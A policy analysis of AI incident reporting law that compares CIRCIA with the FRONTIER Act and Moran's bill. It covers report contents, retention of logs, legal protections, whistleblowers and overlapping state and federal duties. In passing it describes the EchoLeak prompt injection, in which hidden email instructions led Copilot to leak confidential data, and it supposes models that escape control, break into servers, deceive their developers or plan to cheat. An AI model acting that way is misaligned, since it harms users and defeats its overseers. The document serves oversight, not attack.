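However, CISA needs the most sensitive items to assess how well security controls work, which is one purpose the U.S. Code gives for the reports. If 30 companies report break-ins but don't describe their defenses, CISA learns that attacks are common but not which defenses fail. Letting companies answer later and protecting their answers makes more sense than dropping the questions.

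CIRCIA requires CISA to store reports to at least the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, the middle of three levels. An AI law should require the highest level, because a leaked report could reveal how to steal a model's weights or get the model to produce a weapon design.

### Keeping the evidence

CIRCIA also requires companies to preserve data about an incident and lets CISA decide which data and for how long. The proposal sets a minimum of two years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Proposed Regulation on Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The two years run from the date the company submitted the report or should have, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way*, which describes the proposal as if it were in force. The records include system and network logs, traces left by the intruder, and documents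 about any ransom payment.

Two years of data preservation would probably be long enough for AI incidents, but the duty to preserve would start too late. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a developer with a 30-day limit discovered a break-in by one of its agents 45 days after it happened, the developer might already have deleted the evidence.

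Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation is needed. They suggest longer periods from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or view weapon-related material. They also recognize the loss of privacy, since complete logs contain users' conversations and some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing.

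Privacy is less of an obstacle when a developer uses a model internally, and outsiders are also least likely to notice an incident there. Congress could require developers to keep complete logs of internal agent use for a year, and to preserve everything relevant once they suspect a reportable incident. Developers should also have to keep a copy of the exact model version involved, because investigators may need to rerun it. Neither AI bill requires any of this. The FRONTIER Act sets retention periods for audit reports and redacted information, but not for incident logs.

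### What the company gets in return

CIRCIA offers companies legal protection in exchange for candor. The table compares its terms with those of the two AI bills.

| Term | CIRCIA | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Reports exempt under federal, state and local law | No exemption for incident reports | Reports exempt under federal, state and local law |
| Legal privilege | Reporting does not waive it | No provision | Reporting does not waive it |
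| Report as evidence | Inadmissible in any proceeding | No provision | Inadmissible against the developer that reported |
| Regulators' use against the reporter | Prohibited, with exceptions | No provision | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Power to demand more information | Request, then subpoena | No general power; outside assessments of very large developers | Inspection and subpoena |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | None in the statute | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

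Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers to keep the findings confidential in later lawsuits. Without the privilege clause, sharing those findings with the government could end that confidentiality.

Under the U.S. Code, neither the report nor any document created for "the sole purpose" of preparing it can be used as evidence. The opposing side in a lawsuit can still obtain other records. If a hospital copies a line from a server log into its report, a patient who sues cannot use the report but can demand the log.

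CIRCIA also has a liability shield, but it blocks only lawsuits based solely on the act of reporting. A supplier could not sue a hospital for telling CISA about a flaw in the supplier's software, but patients could still sue the hospital for poor security.

The limit on regulators applies only to information they obtained solely through a report to CISA, so an agency that learns the same facts from a newspaper can act on them. The limit also doesn't apply if the agency has expressly agreed to accept reports to CISA in place of the reports it requires. Agencies may use the reports when writing general cybersecurity rules.

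CIRCIA lets the federal government use reports to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from an incident. In a cyberattack the suspect is normally the intruder, but if an AI model acted without an outside attacker, the only possible suspects might be the developer and its staff. Anyone copying this provision into an AI rule would need to decide whether to let the government use reports to prosecute them.

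### What happens when a company does not report

CIRCIA's enforcement procedure, also in the U.S. Code, starts when CISA's director has reason to believe that a company failed to report. The director can base this belief on news coverage or on information the government already has.

1. The director may ask the company for information.
2. If the company has not answered adequately after 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand.
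3. If the company does not comply, the director may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

An answer to the initial request gets the same protection as a report, but an answer to a subpoena does not. If a subpoenaed answer suggests grounds for a prosecution or regulatory action, the director may pass it to the Attorney General or a regulator to use against the company. The statute extends the public-records exemption and the bar on use as evidence to answers to requests but does not mention subpoenaed answers, so a company that waits for a subpoena will probably lose those protections too.

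This gives companies a good reason to answer the first request but a weak one to report on time. A company that hides an incident, gets caught and answers the request within 72 hours keeps all its protections and pays no fine under the statute. Federal contractors also risk being cut off from government contracts, because the Department of Homeland Security's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) include a section on referrals for suspension and debarment.

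The procedure also depends on CISA hearing about the incident from someone else. Since the only evidence of an AI incident may be in the developer's own logs, an AI agency needs the power to inspect records without first having reason to suspect a particular incident.

### What the AI bills require

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives draft, names only three specific items for an incident report: the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It also calls for "information relating to such incident", without saying what that includes. The Under Secretary could add items by regulation, but the draft sets no deadline for doing so. Until a regulation was issued, a developer could send a few lines and argue that it had complied.

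Leaving details to regulation is sensible because the useful questions will change with the technology. But Congress could write a minimum list of report contents into the bill and let the agency add to it, as Congress did with CIRCIA.

The bill's confidentiality terms are also incomplete. The Under Secretary must limit access to people with a specific need to know, and must anonymize and aggregate incident information in an annual report to Congress and the President. But the bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only the outside assessments of very large developers. A developer could still invoke that act's general exemption for confidential business information, but it might have to defend each claim separately.

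State attorneys general may opt in to receive the incident reports, and the bill does not exempt their copies from state public-records laws. Congress should extend the exemption to incident reports and the states' copies. It should also cite the specific paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act, as CIRCIA and Moran's bill do, because a 2009 amendment requires new exemptions to cite it.

The bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to ask follow-up questions. After an incident, the Under Secretary may order a very large developer to undergo an assessment by a licensed outside organization, which can see unredacted records and speak to staff. For any other frontier developer, the agency would have to rely on the report, whatever its regulations required, or a lawsuit by the Attorney General. A power to request information, backed by subpoena power, would close this gap.

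Moran's draft House bill is stronger here. It requires a description of the event, any suspected attacker, any safeguard that failed, other known causes, and the implications for national security or public safety. It doesn't require the date of the event or the model's version, though the Secretary could require both. The Secretary could also inspect records, take testimony under oath, and order a developer to produce anything it had omitted.

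Those powers exist to check compliance with the reporting duty, not to investigate the incident. In practice the two overlap, because the Secretary can't judge whether a report is complete without knowing roughly what happened. The bill's more serious flaw is that it protects all "information submitted under this section" without saying whether that includes subpoenaed records. A developer that had concealed an incident could claim the same protection as one that had reported it. Congress should copy CIRCIA's distinction between voluntary and compelled answers.

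### Protecting a company that reports on its own product

Without legal protection, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to make its reports as uninformative as possible. An engineer's draft might say that the team switched off a monitoring program for a week to save money. If injured people could use that sentence in court, the lawyers would want to delete it, even though it is the sentence the agency most needs, because other developers may be doing the same thing. A fine for not reporting does little to prevent such deletions, since a developer can avoid it with a report that is prompt, accurate and nearly empty. The lawyers might also delay the report by arguing that nobody yet had a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

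The objection is that a developer's report, unlike a report from a hacked hospital, may contain the best explanation of why the developer's product hurt someone. CIRCIA's wording would leave the developer's logs available to a court but could exclude an analysis written for the report. A developer might therefore conduct its whole investigation as preparation for the report, and injured people would have only logs that they could not interpret without access to the model.

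The word "sole" limits this tactic, because a developer that also used the analysis to repair its model could not easily claim that it wrote the analysis only for the agency. A court would still have to decide why the developer wrote it. An AI law could avoid that dispute by stating that the protection never covers logs, test results or analyses of an incident's cause. The law would still protect the report itself, along with drafts and messages about how to write it.

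Stopping regulators from using the report is harder to justify. If a developer reports that it can't control a model, the government must be able to act on that information. Moran's bill allows agencies to use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. But an order to withdraw a model would be both a response to a risk and a form of regulation, so the developer could argue that the bill prohibits it. The dispute might outlast the emergency.

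A better rule would keep CIRCIA's protections for the report itself but let the agency use any report to restrict a model or require repairs. The agency could also consider a report of serious harm when deciding on a penalty, but not a report of a near miss or a newly discovered capability, because the developer could often have left those unreported without anyone finding out.

Protection should also depend on the developer reporting before the agency asks. CIRCIA's more generous rule suits a victim that may not have understood its duty, but a frontier developer has the staff to know what the law requires. A developer that misses the deadline should still get some protection if it reports voluntarily, or it would have a reason to stay silent.

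### Employees and the public

Stronger legal protection for a developer's report increases the government's need for other sources of information. Under Moran's bill, a developer could still be held liable based on independently obtained information, but the bill gives employees and the public no channel for providing it.

The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel is open to any "member of the public", which presumably includes employees. But the July text does not prohibit a developer from firing an employee who uses it. The June discussion draft reportedly had whistleblower terms, which the sponsors left out of the July text. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against some employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but protection for using a federal channel should not depend on which state an employee works in.

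Confidentiality alone is weak protection, because when few people know about an incident, the details of a report could identify its author. Employees might also fear a lawsuit over trade secrets. Federal law protects someone who confidentially gives the government a trade secret in order to report a suspected violation of law, but a model can escape control without anyone having broken the law. An engineer who contacted the agency on the first day, while the developer still had two days left to report, might have no violation to report.

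Congress should prohibit retaliation against employees, contractors and outside evaluators who report what they reasonably believe is a reportable incident, even if they turn out to be wrong. It should also make nondisclosure agreements unenforceable against these reports. Some reports will be mistaken, and some will come from people with a grievance, but the harm is limited if the reports go only to the government. The agency should check each report against the developer's records without revealing who sent it.

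### A minimum AI report

CIRCIA's list needs some changes for AI. An incident may have no attacker, and the "weakness exploited" may be a training method or an instruction the model misinterpreted. Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes into flaws in how developers built the system, the conditions in which the agent was working, and errors in how it handled the task.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the problem. Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a user's email, and a malicious email with hidden instructions could make it reveal confidential data. Public accounts did not show whether the assistant had failed to recognize the instructions as an attack or had recognized them and followed them anyway. Those two failures may need different repairs, and an investigator would need the assistant's logs to tell which one had occurred.

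The following list combines their recommendations with CIRCIA's required contents. The first three items make up the short first notice, and the others can wait for the full report.

| Field | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Contact | A person who can answer the agency's questions at any hour |
| Event | What seems to have happened, whether it is continuing, and which outside people or systems it has affected |
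| Containment | What the developer has done so far, and whether it worked |
| Dates | When the event began and ended, when the first alert appeared, and when staff recognized the problem |
| Model | The exact model and system version, its settings, and whether the use was internal, a test or public |
| Task | The instructions the model received and any outside material that influenced it |
| Tools and access | The tools the model could use, what it did with them, and how it got any passwords or permissions |
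| Safeguards | Which protections were in place, and which failed, held or were switched off |
| Activity record | Relevant excerpts from the logs, with personal information removed |
| Recent changes | Changes to training, software or safeguards that may have contributed, and other models that share them |
| Cause | The likely causes, the evidence for each, and what remains unknown |
| Preserved evidence | Which records the developer has kept, and until when |

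The full list goes further in places than Ezell and colleagues recommend. They would have developers keep change logs and give them to investigators on request. The list adds a short summary of those logs to the report, which would help the agency see whether other models have the same fault. The recommendations from Ezell and colleagues have not been tested in a real investigation with full access to the records, so the agency should revise the list after its first few cases.

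The activity record should include relevant parts of the model's reasoning trace, the text some models produce while working through a task. The trace can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues caution that the trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so the agency should compare it with what the model did.

The report's fields should depend on the type of incident. For a theft of model weights, the developer should describe the intrusion much as a CIRCIA report would and identify which weights the thieves took. For a dangerous capability, the developer should describe the test, the result and the safeguards that would apply on release.

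An incident report should never include working instructions for a weapon, even if the model produced them. The developer can describe the output in general terms and keep the original at its offices, where cleared investigators can examine it.

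## Avoiding duplicate reports to several regulators

One breach can require a company to report different facts to several regulators by different deadlines. Suppose CISA's rule has taken effect as proposed in 2024, and a publicly traded company runs hospitals and does medical research for the Defense Department. On Monday, 3 May 2027, its staff notice an unfamiliar login on a server that holds research data and patient records. The company could have to file four federal reports.

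| Recipient | What starts the reporting period | When that happens | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Discovering an incident that may have affected defense data | 3 May | 6 May (72 hours) |
| CISA | Reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred | 4 May | 7 May (72 hours) |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | 10 May | 14 May (four business days) |
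| Department of Health and Human Services | Discovering that intruders took the records of 500 or more patients | 7 May | 6 July (60 days at most) |

The law firm Wiley Rein points out on Mondaq that CIRCIA will not replace the duties to report incidents to the Defense Department or the SEC. Wiley gives the SEC's deadline as four days, but it is four business days.

The people trying to remove the intruder also have to supply the facts for these reports. The first report is due before anyone knows about the patient records, so later reports may differ from it, and the company may have to explain the difference to a regulator or a court.

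Some of this duplication serves a purpose. The SEC filing is public so that investors can learn what the incident may cost them. The report to CISA is confidential and describes how the intruders got in, which the company should not publish while they are still there. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers who want to harmonize cyber reporting need a framework that ties reports to policy purposes. By that standard, the SEC filing should stay separate, but the Defense Department and CISA both want technical details of the attack and could probably share a report.

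In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 overlapping federal reporting requirements, of which 45 were in force under 22 agencies and the rest were proposed. Its proposals, which did not bind other agencies, were to adopt a common definition of a reportable incident, a common deadline and a common form, and to study a single website for filing reports. The department also asked Congress to remove legal obstacles to harmonization.

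### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting an incident to CISA if the law already requires the company to report it to another federal agency. According to Fein and colleagues, this exception applies only if the other report contains substantially similar information and is due within a substantially similar time, and the other agency has an agreement to share it with CISA.

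In the example, only the Defense Department's report could meet these conditions. The SEC's deadline depends on a decision that may come weeks after the breach, and its public filing leaves out most of the technical detail. The health department allows 60 days, far longer than 72 hours. Even with every agreement in place, the company would send three reports instead of four.

An agreement with the Defense Department would nevertheless help many companies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2024 proposal would cover 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors that already report to the department. That is about 23 percent of the organizations CISA expected to cover. These contractors would still have to report separately to CISA for incidents outside the Defense Department's rule, such as an attack that touched no defense data or work.

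CISA may not have any agreements with other agencies yet. Fein and colleagues note that the 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that would satisfy the exception. Officials have promised agreements, but as of June 2026 they had given few details of their progress, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). CISA could still announce agreements alongside the final rule.

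CISA cannot make these agreements alone. CIRCIA set up a council to coordinate federal reporting requirements but gave it no power to change another agency's rules. A regulator that already gets the report it wants has little reason to redesign its form for CISA. Under CIRCIA's 24-hour sharing rule, CISA would receive a report sent to the Defense Department even without an agreement, but the company would still have to report to CISA separately.

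The exception also works in the opposite direction from what some in Congress wanted, because it lets a report to another agency replace the one to CISA. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, told a conference in June that there were already many reporting rules and that "we wanted this to be the one." For that to happen, other agencies would have to accept a report to CISA in place of their own. CIRCIA allows them to do so but does not require it, and a company that used its CISA report to meet another agency's requirement would lose CIRCIA's limit on how that agency may use the report.

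### Assurances and doubts about the final rule

On 29 September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). CISA sent the rule to OIRA two days later, so he was probably describing a nearly finished text. He had similarly told an audience in March that the administration wanted incident reporting that "makes sense to industry" (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026)).

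However, a rule can fit into existing requirements without excusing anyone from filing a report. CISA could, for example, use the same terms as other agencies and still require its own form. Geller (2026) reported on 19 November, in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, that Cairncross is leaving after losing favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security. His departure need not change the rule, but agreements will probably take longer if no senior official presses the agencies to sign them.

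At a town hall on 15 June that drew about 250 people, speakers from healthcare, car manufacturing and other sectors told CISA that its proposed rule would create overlapping reports (Bloomberg Government, *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule*, 2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, had earlier urged CISA to use the rule's delay to take in industry's suggestions, according to CyberScoop.

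Fein and colleagues report that CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard. They expect limited harmonization, which seems the safer prediction. CISA could loosen its standard in the final rule, but no company would benefit until another agency signed an agreement with CISA.

### Who would hear about an AI incident

A frontier developer may deal with fewer regulators than the hospital company, but those regulators belong to more governments. State reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and, from January 2027, to New York's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 will add a third state recipient if its reporting duty works like California's and New York's. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European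 Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

A covered entity would also have to report the event to CISA if it was a substantial cyber incident. Most large developers would probably be covered entities under the 2024 proposal, because they belong to the information technology sector and exceed the proposal's size limits. A listed developer might also have to file with the SEC, and one with defense contracts might have to report to the Defense Department.

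Few events would require reports to all of these recipients, because the laws define incidents so differently. The table compares three events in which nobody is hurt and assumes that CISA's final rule matches the proposed rule.

| Event | California and New York | CISA | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign spies hack a developer and steal a model's weights | No report | Report from the developer | Report from the developer |
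| A model breaks into another company's server | No report for loss of control | Report from the other company, if it is a covered entity and the break-in is substantial | Report from the developer, if this counts as loss of control |
| A model deceives its developer during ordinary work, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report from the developer to each state | Normally no report | Report from the developer |

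AI law currently has more gaps than duplicates for events that look harmless but are dangerous. Only the deception would lead to the same report twice, and the company whose model caused the break-in might file no report. A drafter who removed overlapping duties without comparing their definitions could easily widen the gaps.

The overlapping reports on the break-in are both worth keeping, because the company that owns the server knows what the intruder touched and the developer knows what the model was trying to do. But the two agencies need a way to discover that the reports concern the same event. Each form could include fields for the names of other affected companies and the reference number of any related report.

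Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would also go to the Under Secretary and any state attorneys general who opted in. The bill doesn't provide for copying reports to the state offices that receive them now, so California's Office of Emergency Services would depend on the state's attorney general to pass them on.

### When federal compliance satisfies California

SB 53 already contains a way to avoid duplicate reports. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

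A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to the office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet that standard also violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

This is more generous than CIRCIA's exception, which excuses a company only if CISA will get the information from another agency. California can accept a federal standard that does not require any report to the state, so the office could spare developers a second report without negotiating an agreement with the federal government. But California might then not hear about incidents involving its own developers, and the office would have less to put in the anonymized annual report it must produce from 2027.

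The enforcement clause makes up for some of that loss. If a developer ignored the federal duty and the Justice Department chose not to sue, California could still act against the developer for breaking state law. Companies would follow a single standard that either government could enforce.

The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify for designation because it covers more events than SB 53 and has a shorter ordinary deadline. Its case is weaker in one respect, since its 24-hour warning goes only to law enforcement. CIRCIA would probably not qualify, because Congress wrote it for cyber incidents in general rather than for catastrophic risks from AI.

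California can also designate guidance, so Congress does not have to act first. If the Commerce Department published a suitable incident reporting standard for developers to follow voluntarily, the office could designate it. A developer that declared its intention to use the standard would then have to follow it or break state law. The office does not have to designate any standard, so developers cannot count on this option.

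### Two ways to treat state laws

Congress could also prevent duplicate reports by having federal law override state law (preemption). The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, transparency about catastrophic risk, and outside audits. Trahan's November summary instead proposes "floor preemption," which Broadband Breakfast reports would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the bill.

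The July wording is ambiguous. A state could argue that an obligation is "new" only if the state imposes it after the federal law passes, which would leave SB 53 and its reporting requirements in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the clause as aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws. The sponsors' FAQ for the earlier discussion draft (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) likewise referred to making the three laws federal. If Congress wants to displace these laws, it should name them or delete "new."

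Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that floor preemption raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. The outcome also depends on whether a court compares whole laws or individual clauses. California's reporting duty looks weaker than the July bill's when each is taken as a whole, but a clause-by-clause comparison might preserve California's 24-hour warning to agencies other than the police.

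New York's duty is harder to classify as stronger or weaker than the federal one, because it combines the July bill's deadline with California's narrower definition. If a state amended its law to match the federal definition exactly, its duty would be as protective as the federal one. The floor, as reported, covers stronger and weaker laws but not equal ones, which are the most likely to require purely duplicate reports. Congress should provide that a federal report satisfies any state duty that requires nothing more.

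The choice between the two approaches may therefore affect future incident reporting laws more than existing ones. A federal floor would let a state respond to a new danger by requiring reports of near misses or dangerous capabilities, while the July bill would prevent this even if Congress took years to respond. The full text of the new version could change this comparison, since Trahan reportedly plans to expand the federal duty.

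### The cases for and against displacing state duties

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel on 1 December that differing state rules would burden companies operating nationwide, especially smaller ones, and that states might define AI products differently. Keith reports that Schruers said preemption was not an objective in itself and that "the real question" was whether the country had a harmonized approach.

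The concern about definitions applies directly to incident reporting, since a developer might have to analyze one event under several tests during an emergency. The concern about small businesses does not apply well, because the main frontier laws cover only developers that train extremely large models. Schruers's example of conflicting rules came from online safety laws, which require companies to verify ages while limiting the data they may keep to do it. A company may be unable to obey both of those rules, whereas it can obey two reporting laws by sending two reports, though this is wasteful.

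CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is almost no help in working out the cost of sending an incident report to California as well as the federal government.

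State legislators answer that Congress has not provided a replacement. On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state laws in the Great American AI Act draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that the industry would use such a provision to get state measures struck down in court. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, signed the letter and said at the December panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Trahan's July summary mentions no time limit on the FRONTIER Act's own bar.

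Fiefia is less opposed to a federal reporting system than his criticism suggests. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states but have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of frontier incident reports. His own bill would have required safety incidents to be reported to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. If his bill covered the same events as the federal bill, even a federal minimum standard would probably displace that duty, because the federal deadline is shorter. The argument for state action is strongest while no federal duty exists, including during any gap between the start of preemption and the start of federal reporting.

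The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Its president, Alan Butler, argued at the panel that ordinary conflict preemption could then settle direct disagreements between state and federal law. Under that doctrine, state law gives way when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the federal one. EPIC's approach would protect against a weak federal bill, but it would do little to reduce duplicate reports, because a company can usually file both.

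Butler has a stronger case about attempts to displace state laws without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law already preempts some of them. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. Neither the order nor the proposed statement cancels a state reporting duty by itself, so a developer should keep reporting to California unless a court or Congress relieves it of that duty.

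### One form for several authorities

A common form with automatic sharing could reduce duplicates under either approach to state law. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, an opinion article about CIRCIA, proposes that a company send one complete report to CISA, which would pass it to the other agencies that need it. Each copy would keep the original report's legal protections, and agencies could ask for more information where their work required it.

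For AI incidents, the Commerce Department would be better placed to run such a system, because it would receive the main federal report. A developer would enter the facts once, including whether anyone was hurt, whether someone stole model weights, whether the model entered another organization's systems, and which states' laws apply to the developer. Based on the answers, the portal would send copies to the right authorities and show any extra questions that a particular state required.

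Under the July bill's preemption clause, the portal would mainly connect Commerce with CISA and the attorneys general who had opted in. If federal law instead set only minimum requirements, the portal would save developers more work, because states could keep stricter duties without separate forms. For example, a state that required reports of near misses could add a page to the common form.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the FRONTIER Act supplies part of the legal basis for a shared portal. It would let the Under Secretary issue regulations on the format of reports and on sending them securely to state attorneys general. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government. But neither text requires a common form, and a common form would not by itself merge the separate legal duties to report. Congress should provide that a complete and timely filing through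 the portal counts as filing with every participating authority, even if the portal sends a copy late or to the wrong office.

The portal could work even if the deadlines differ. The developer could send the short first notice by the earliest deadline that applied, and the portal could forward the rest as the developer completed it. Different definitions are harder to reconcile, because someone must still decide whether an event is reportable. Factual questions would help, since an engineer can usually tell more easily whether a model entered another company's server than whether the event was a "loss of control."

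Each agency that receives a report needs its own confidentiality rules. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law if developers submit them to the Office of Emergency Services under the state's reporting duty. That exemption might not cover the attorney general's copy of a federal report. CIRCIA's full protections should not apply to every copy, though they might under the SC Media proposal. The copy sent to CISA could keep CIRCIA's limits without preventing Commerce from acting on its own.

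A shared portal would also be an attractive target for spies, so it should send each authority only the fields it needs. For example, a state office that has to warn the public does not need to know how thieves reached a model's weights.

Developers would probably still have to report separately in Europe. Congress cannot make the AI Office accept an American form, and a developer may need to remove details that bear on U.S. national security before sending a report abroad. The Commerce Department could still ask the AI Office to agree on common names for basic fields, such as the model version, the dates and the harm, so developers could reuse most of what they had written.

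Duplicate reports to Commerce and CISA are easier for Congress to prevent. A theft of model weights could trigger both federal duties, and both set a 72-hour deadline that starts from nearly the same event. The timing would satisfy CIRCIA's exception, but the contents might not, because the FRONTIER Act requires so few items in its report. The common form could include CIRCIA's questions whenever an incident involved an intrusion. Congress should also order the two agencies to sign an agreement to share reports by a fixed date. The law should provide that, if they miss the date, a developer that answers CIRCIA's questions for Commerce has also reported to CISA.

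## Getting the rule finished: why CIRCIA's is late

CISA sent its final rule to OIRA almost a year after the statutory deadline for publishing it. Congress had provided no fallback for a missed deadline, so no company has had to report under CIRCIA in the meantime.

### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | President Biden signs CIRCIA |
| 15 March 2024 | Deadline for the proposal |
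| 4 April 2024 | CISA publishes the proposal |
| 4 September 2025 | CISA confirms that it plans to publish the final rule in May 2026 |
| 4 October 2025 | Deadline for the final rule |
| 13 February 2026 | CISA announces town halls for 9 March to 2 April |
| Spring 2026 | A lapse in Homeland Security funding postpones the town halls, and CISA misses its May target |
| 15–18 June 2026 | CISA holds the town halls |
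| July 2026 | The government's regulatory agenda sets a new target of September |
| 1 October 2026 | CISA, having missed the September target, sends the rule to OIRA |
| 11 November 2026 | The rule is still at OIRA |

More than 1,200 people took part in the town halls, according to Hunton (2026). The rule's status on 11 November comes from MeriTalk, which checked federal regulatory records.

In October, the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the White House has often cleared final rules within a few weeks. By 11 November, this one had been under review for 41 days. Companies can ask to meet White House officials during the review, so the text could still change. The firm suggested that they raise the rule's scope, its deadlines and its overlap with other requirements.

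A major rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. If OIRA used its initial 90 days and CISA published the rule immediately, on 30 December, companies would have to start reporting around 1 March 2027 at the earliest, almost five years after Biden signed the law.

### What caused the delay

CISA had 24 months to write a proposal and missed that deadline by 20 days. It then had 18 months to publish a final rule, but took almost 30 just to send one to OIRA for review. The delay must therefore be mainly due to what happened after April 2024.

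This timing is evidence against one common explanation for the delay, that the statute left the key definitions to CISA. Writing those definitions should have slowed the proposal, but it barely did. Leaving them to CISA does help explain why Congress allowed so much time. It also kept the most contentious questions open, because commenters could not have asked CISA for a different definition of "covered entity" if Congress had written a complete one.

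The breadth of the proposal better explains the delay. In *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, Wiley Rein attributed the extra time to "significant public and industry pushback". The firm advises companies that would have to report, but CISA's conduct supports the firm's account. In February 2026, 22 months after publishing the proposal, CISA was still asking whether it should change or drop the size test. It would have had little reason to ask for more comments if it had only needed time to read the ones it had.

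According to Hunton, CISA attributed its May 2026 target to the number of comments and a wish to streamline the rule. Both reasons are hard to separate from the proposal's breadth, since a rule that covers hundreds of thousands of organizations will attract comments from many industries. Handling that many comments is mainly a staffing problem, but someone has to decide the dispute over who should report.

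The change of administration may also have delayed the rule. President Trump took office in January 2025, more than eight months before the deadline, and his appointees may have wanted to reconsider a proposal written under Biden. The wish to streamline the rule fits that explanation, but commenters had also asked for streamlining. A draft of the final rule from before January 2025, if one exists, would show how much CISA had already decided to change.

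The funding lapse explains less of the delay. CISA had missed the legal deadline months before the lapse postponed the town halls. The last town hall moved back 11 weeks, from 2 April to 18 June, and CISA then took 15 weeks to send the rule to OIRA. If it had taken the same 15 weeks after 2 April, it would have sent the rule in mid-July and still missed its May target. The postponement accounts for about a fifth of the delay, though the lapse may have disrupted other work on the rule.

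The final rule should provide better evidence of what caused the delay, because CISA must explain there how it responded to the main objections. Large changes to the definition of "covered entity" would suggest that the dispute over the rule's breadth took up much of the time. If CISA changed little, the new administration's review or a lack of staff would become more likely explanations.

### How lawmakers reacted

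Friedman's *Homeland Security lawmakers react to six-month delay of CISA mandatory incident reporting* (2025) described the reactions of House and Senate Homeland Security committee leaders as "mixed". According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, members of Congress had shared industry's concerns about the proposal's breadth, so some may have preferred a narrower rule even if it came later.

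Lawmakers who wanted the rule sooner had few ways to get it. They could question CISA's officials or use the agency's budget as leverage, but cutting it might have slowed the rule further. Only another statute could have started mandatory reporting without CISA's rule.

### An AI law at the same pace

CIRCIA gave CISA about 42 months from signing to issue a final rule, but CISA took more than 54 months to send the rule to OIRA for review. If an AI law signed on 15 January 2027 moved at the same pace, its rule would reach OIRA in July 2031. If review and the wait for the effective date then took as long as they seem likely to take for CIRCIA, developers would start reporting around the end of 2031.

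A federal AI incident reporting rule could also be late, though CIRCIA's delay doesn't mean it will be. The Commerce Department would be writing a rule for a few developers instead of businesses in 16 sectors, and it could learn from CISA's experience. However, CISA already existed and received voluntary incident reports, while the FRONTIER Act would have Commerce set up a new office.

Moran's bill would give Commerce 180 days to issue its rule, or until 14 July 2027 in this example. The public usually gets about 60 days to comment on a major rule, and OIRA can take 90 days to review the final text. That would leave 30 days to write the proposal, consider the comments and revise the rule. OIRA could work faster, but it may also want to review the proposal before Commerce publishes it. CISA took more than two years just to propose its rule, so Commerce would probably miss this deadline.

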